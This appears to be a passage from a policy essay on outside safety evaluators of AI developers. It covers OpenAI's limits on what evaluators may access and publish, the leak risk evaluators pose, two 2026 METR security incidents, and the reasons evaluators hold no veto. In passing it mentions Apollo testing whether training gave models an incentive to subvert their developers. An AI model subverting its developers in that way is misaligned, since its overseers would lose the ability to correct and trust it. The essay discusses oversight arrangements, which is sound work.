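OpenAI has given several reasons for its approach. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants different organisations to assess the parts of its safety cases that match their expertise. It also wants time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. In 2025, OpenAI said it reviewed outside reports to protect confidential information and check their accuracy.

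The division by expertise makes sense, since specialists in interpretability may know little about monitoring. It also improves security, because a spy inside one evaluator would see only part of OpenAI's work. But it doesn't justify letting OpenAI decide every request for more access, or barring Transluce from publishing anything about internal-only models, which outsiders know least about. OpenAI could redact those models' technical details, as it does other secrets, and still let Transluce report whether the company's tests work on them.

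### Security at the evaluators

A few more readers add little to the risk of a leak. If each reader had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking, adding six evaluators to the 200 employees who receive Anthropic's full risk report would raise the chance of a leak from 18.1% to 18.6%. The evaluators' computers are a bigger concern, because an organisation that works with several developers may hold secrets from all of them and probably has a much smaller security team than any of them.

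METR (2026) reported two security incidents of its own that year. In March, an attacker stole a key to publicly available AI models and used it for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 in credits that a developer had given METR. METR failed to notice sooner partly because it normally uses models heavily. In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to unreleased models probed its systems. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left some unpublished data accessible to outsiders, including a little from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found the mistake and reported it.

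METR investigated both incidents with help from its security consultants and believes that nobody accessed sensitive information in either. The researcher whose key was stolen had no access to sensitive information, so METR's internal barriers limited the harm. The data exposure is more troubling, because METR had put sensitive material in a database that was supposed to contain none. METR has since hired a security lead, expanded its monitoring and separated its public services from its internal systems.

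These incidents are a good reason to have evaluators work on the developer's premises and equipment. If METR's researchers read Anthropic's secrets on Anthropic's laptops, someone who breaks into METR's systems should find much less. The evaluators would still know what they had read, and their notes and draft reports would still need protection. Developers could ask evaluators to meet a security standard before they begin, as long as the standard isn't so high that only large consulting firms can meet it.

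### Why evaluators don't decide

Evaluators can tell a developer whether a safety claim is true, but they don't decide what the developer does next. Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers. If Apollo finds that it did, OpenAI's leaders will still choose whether to retrain the models, restrict them or release them anyway. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

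There are good reasons not to give evaluators a veto. How much risk is acceptable depends on values as well as facts, and knowing how to test a model doesn't entitle evaluators to decide for everyone else. An evaluator that approved a release would also share the blame if something went wrong, and might be slower to report problems with the model. Timing is another obstacle, because Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, and the company could make many decisions about its models before the final report.

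But evaluators can help people with decision-making power use it more effectively. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can halt a release, but without such findings it depends heavily on what the company's leaders tell it. Since Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, the committee may be the only body outside OpenAI's management that sees them.
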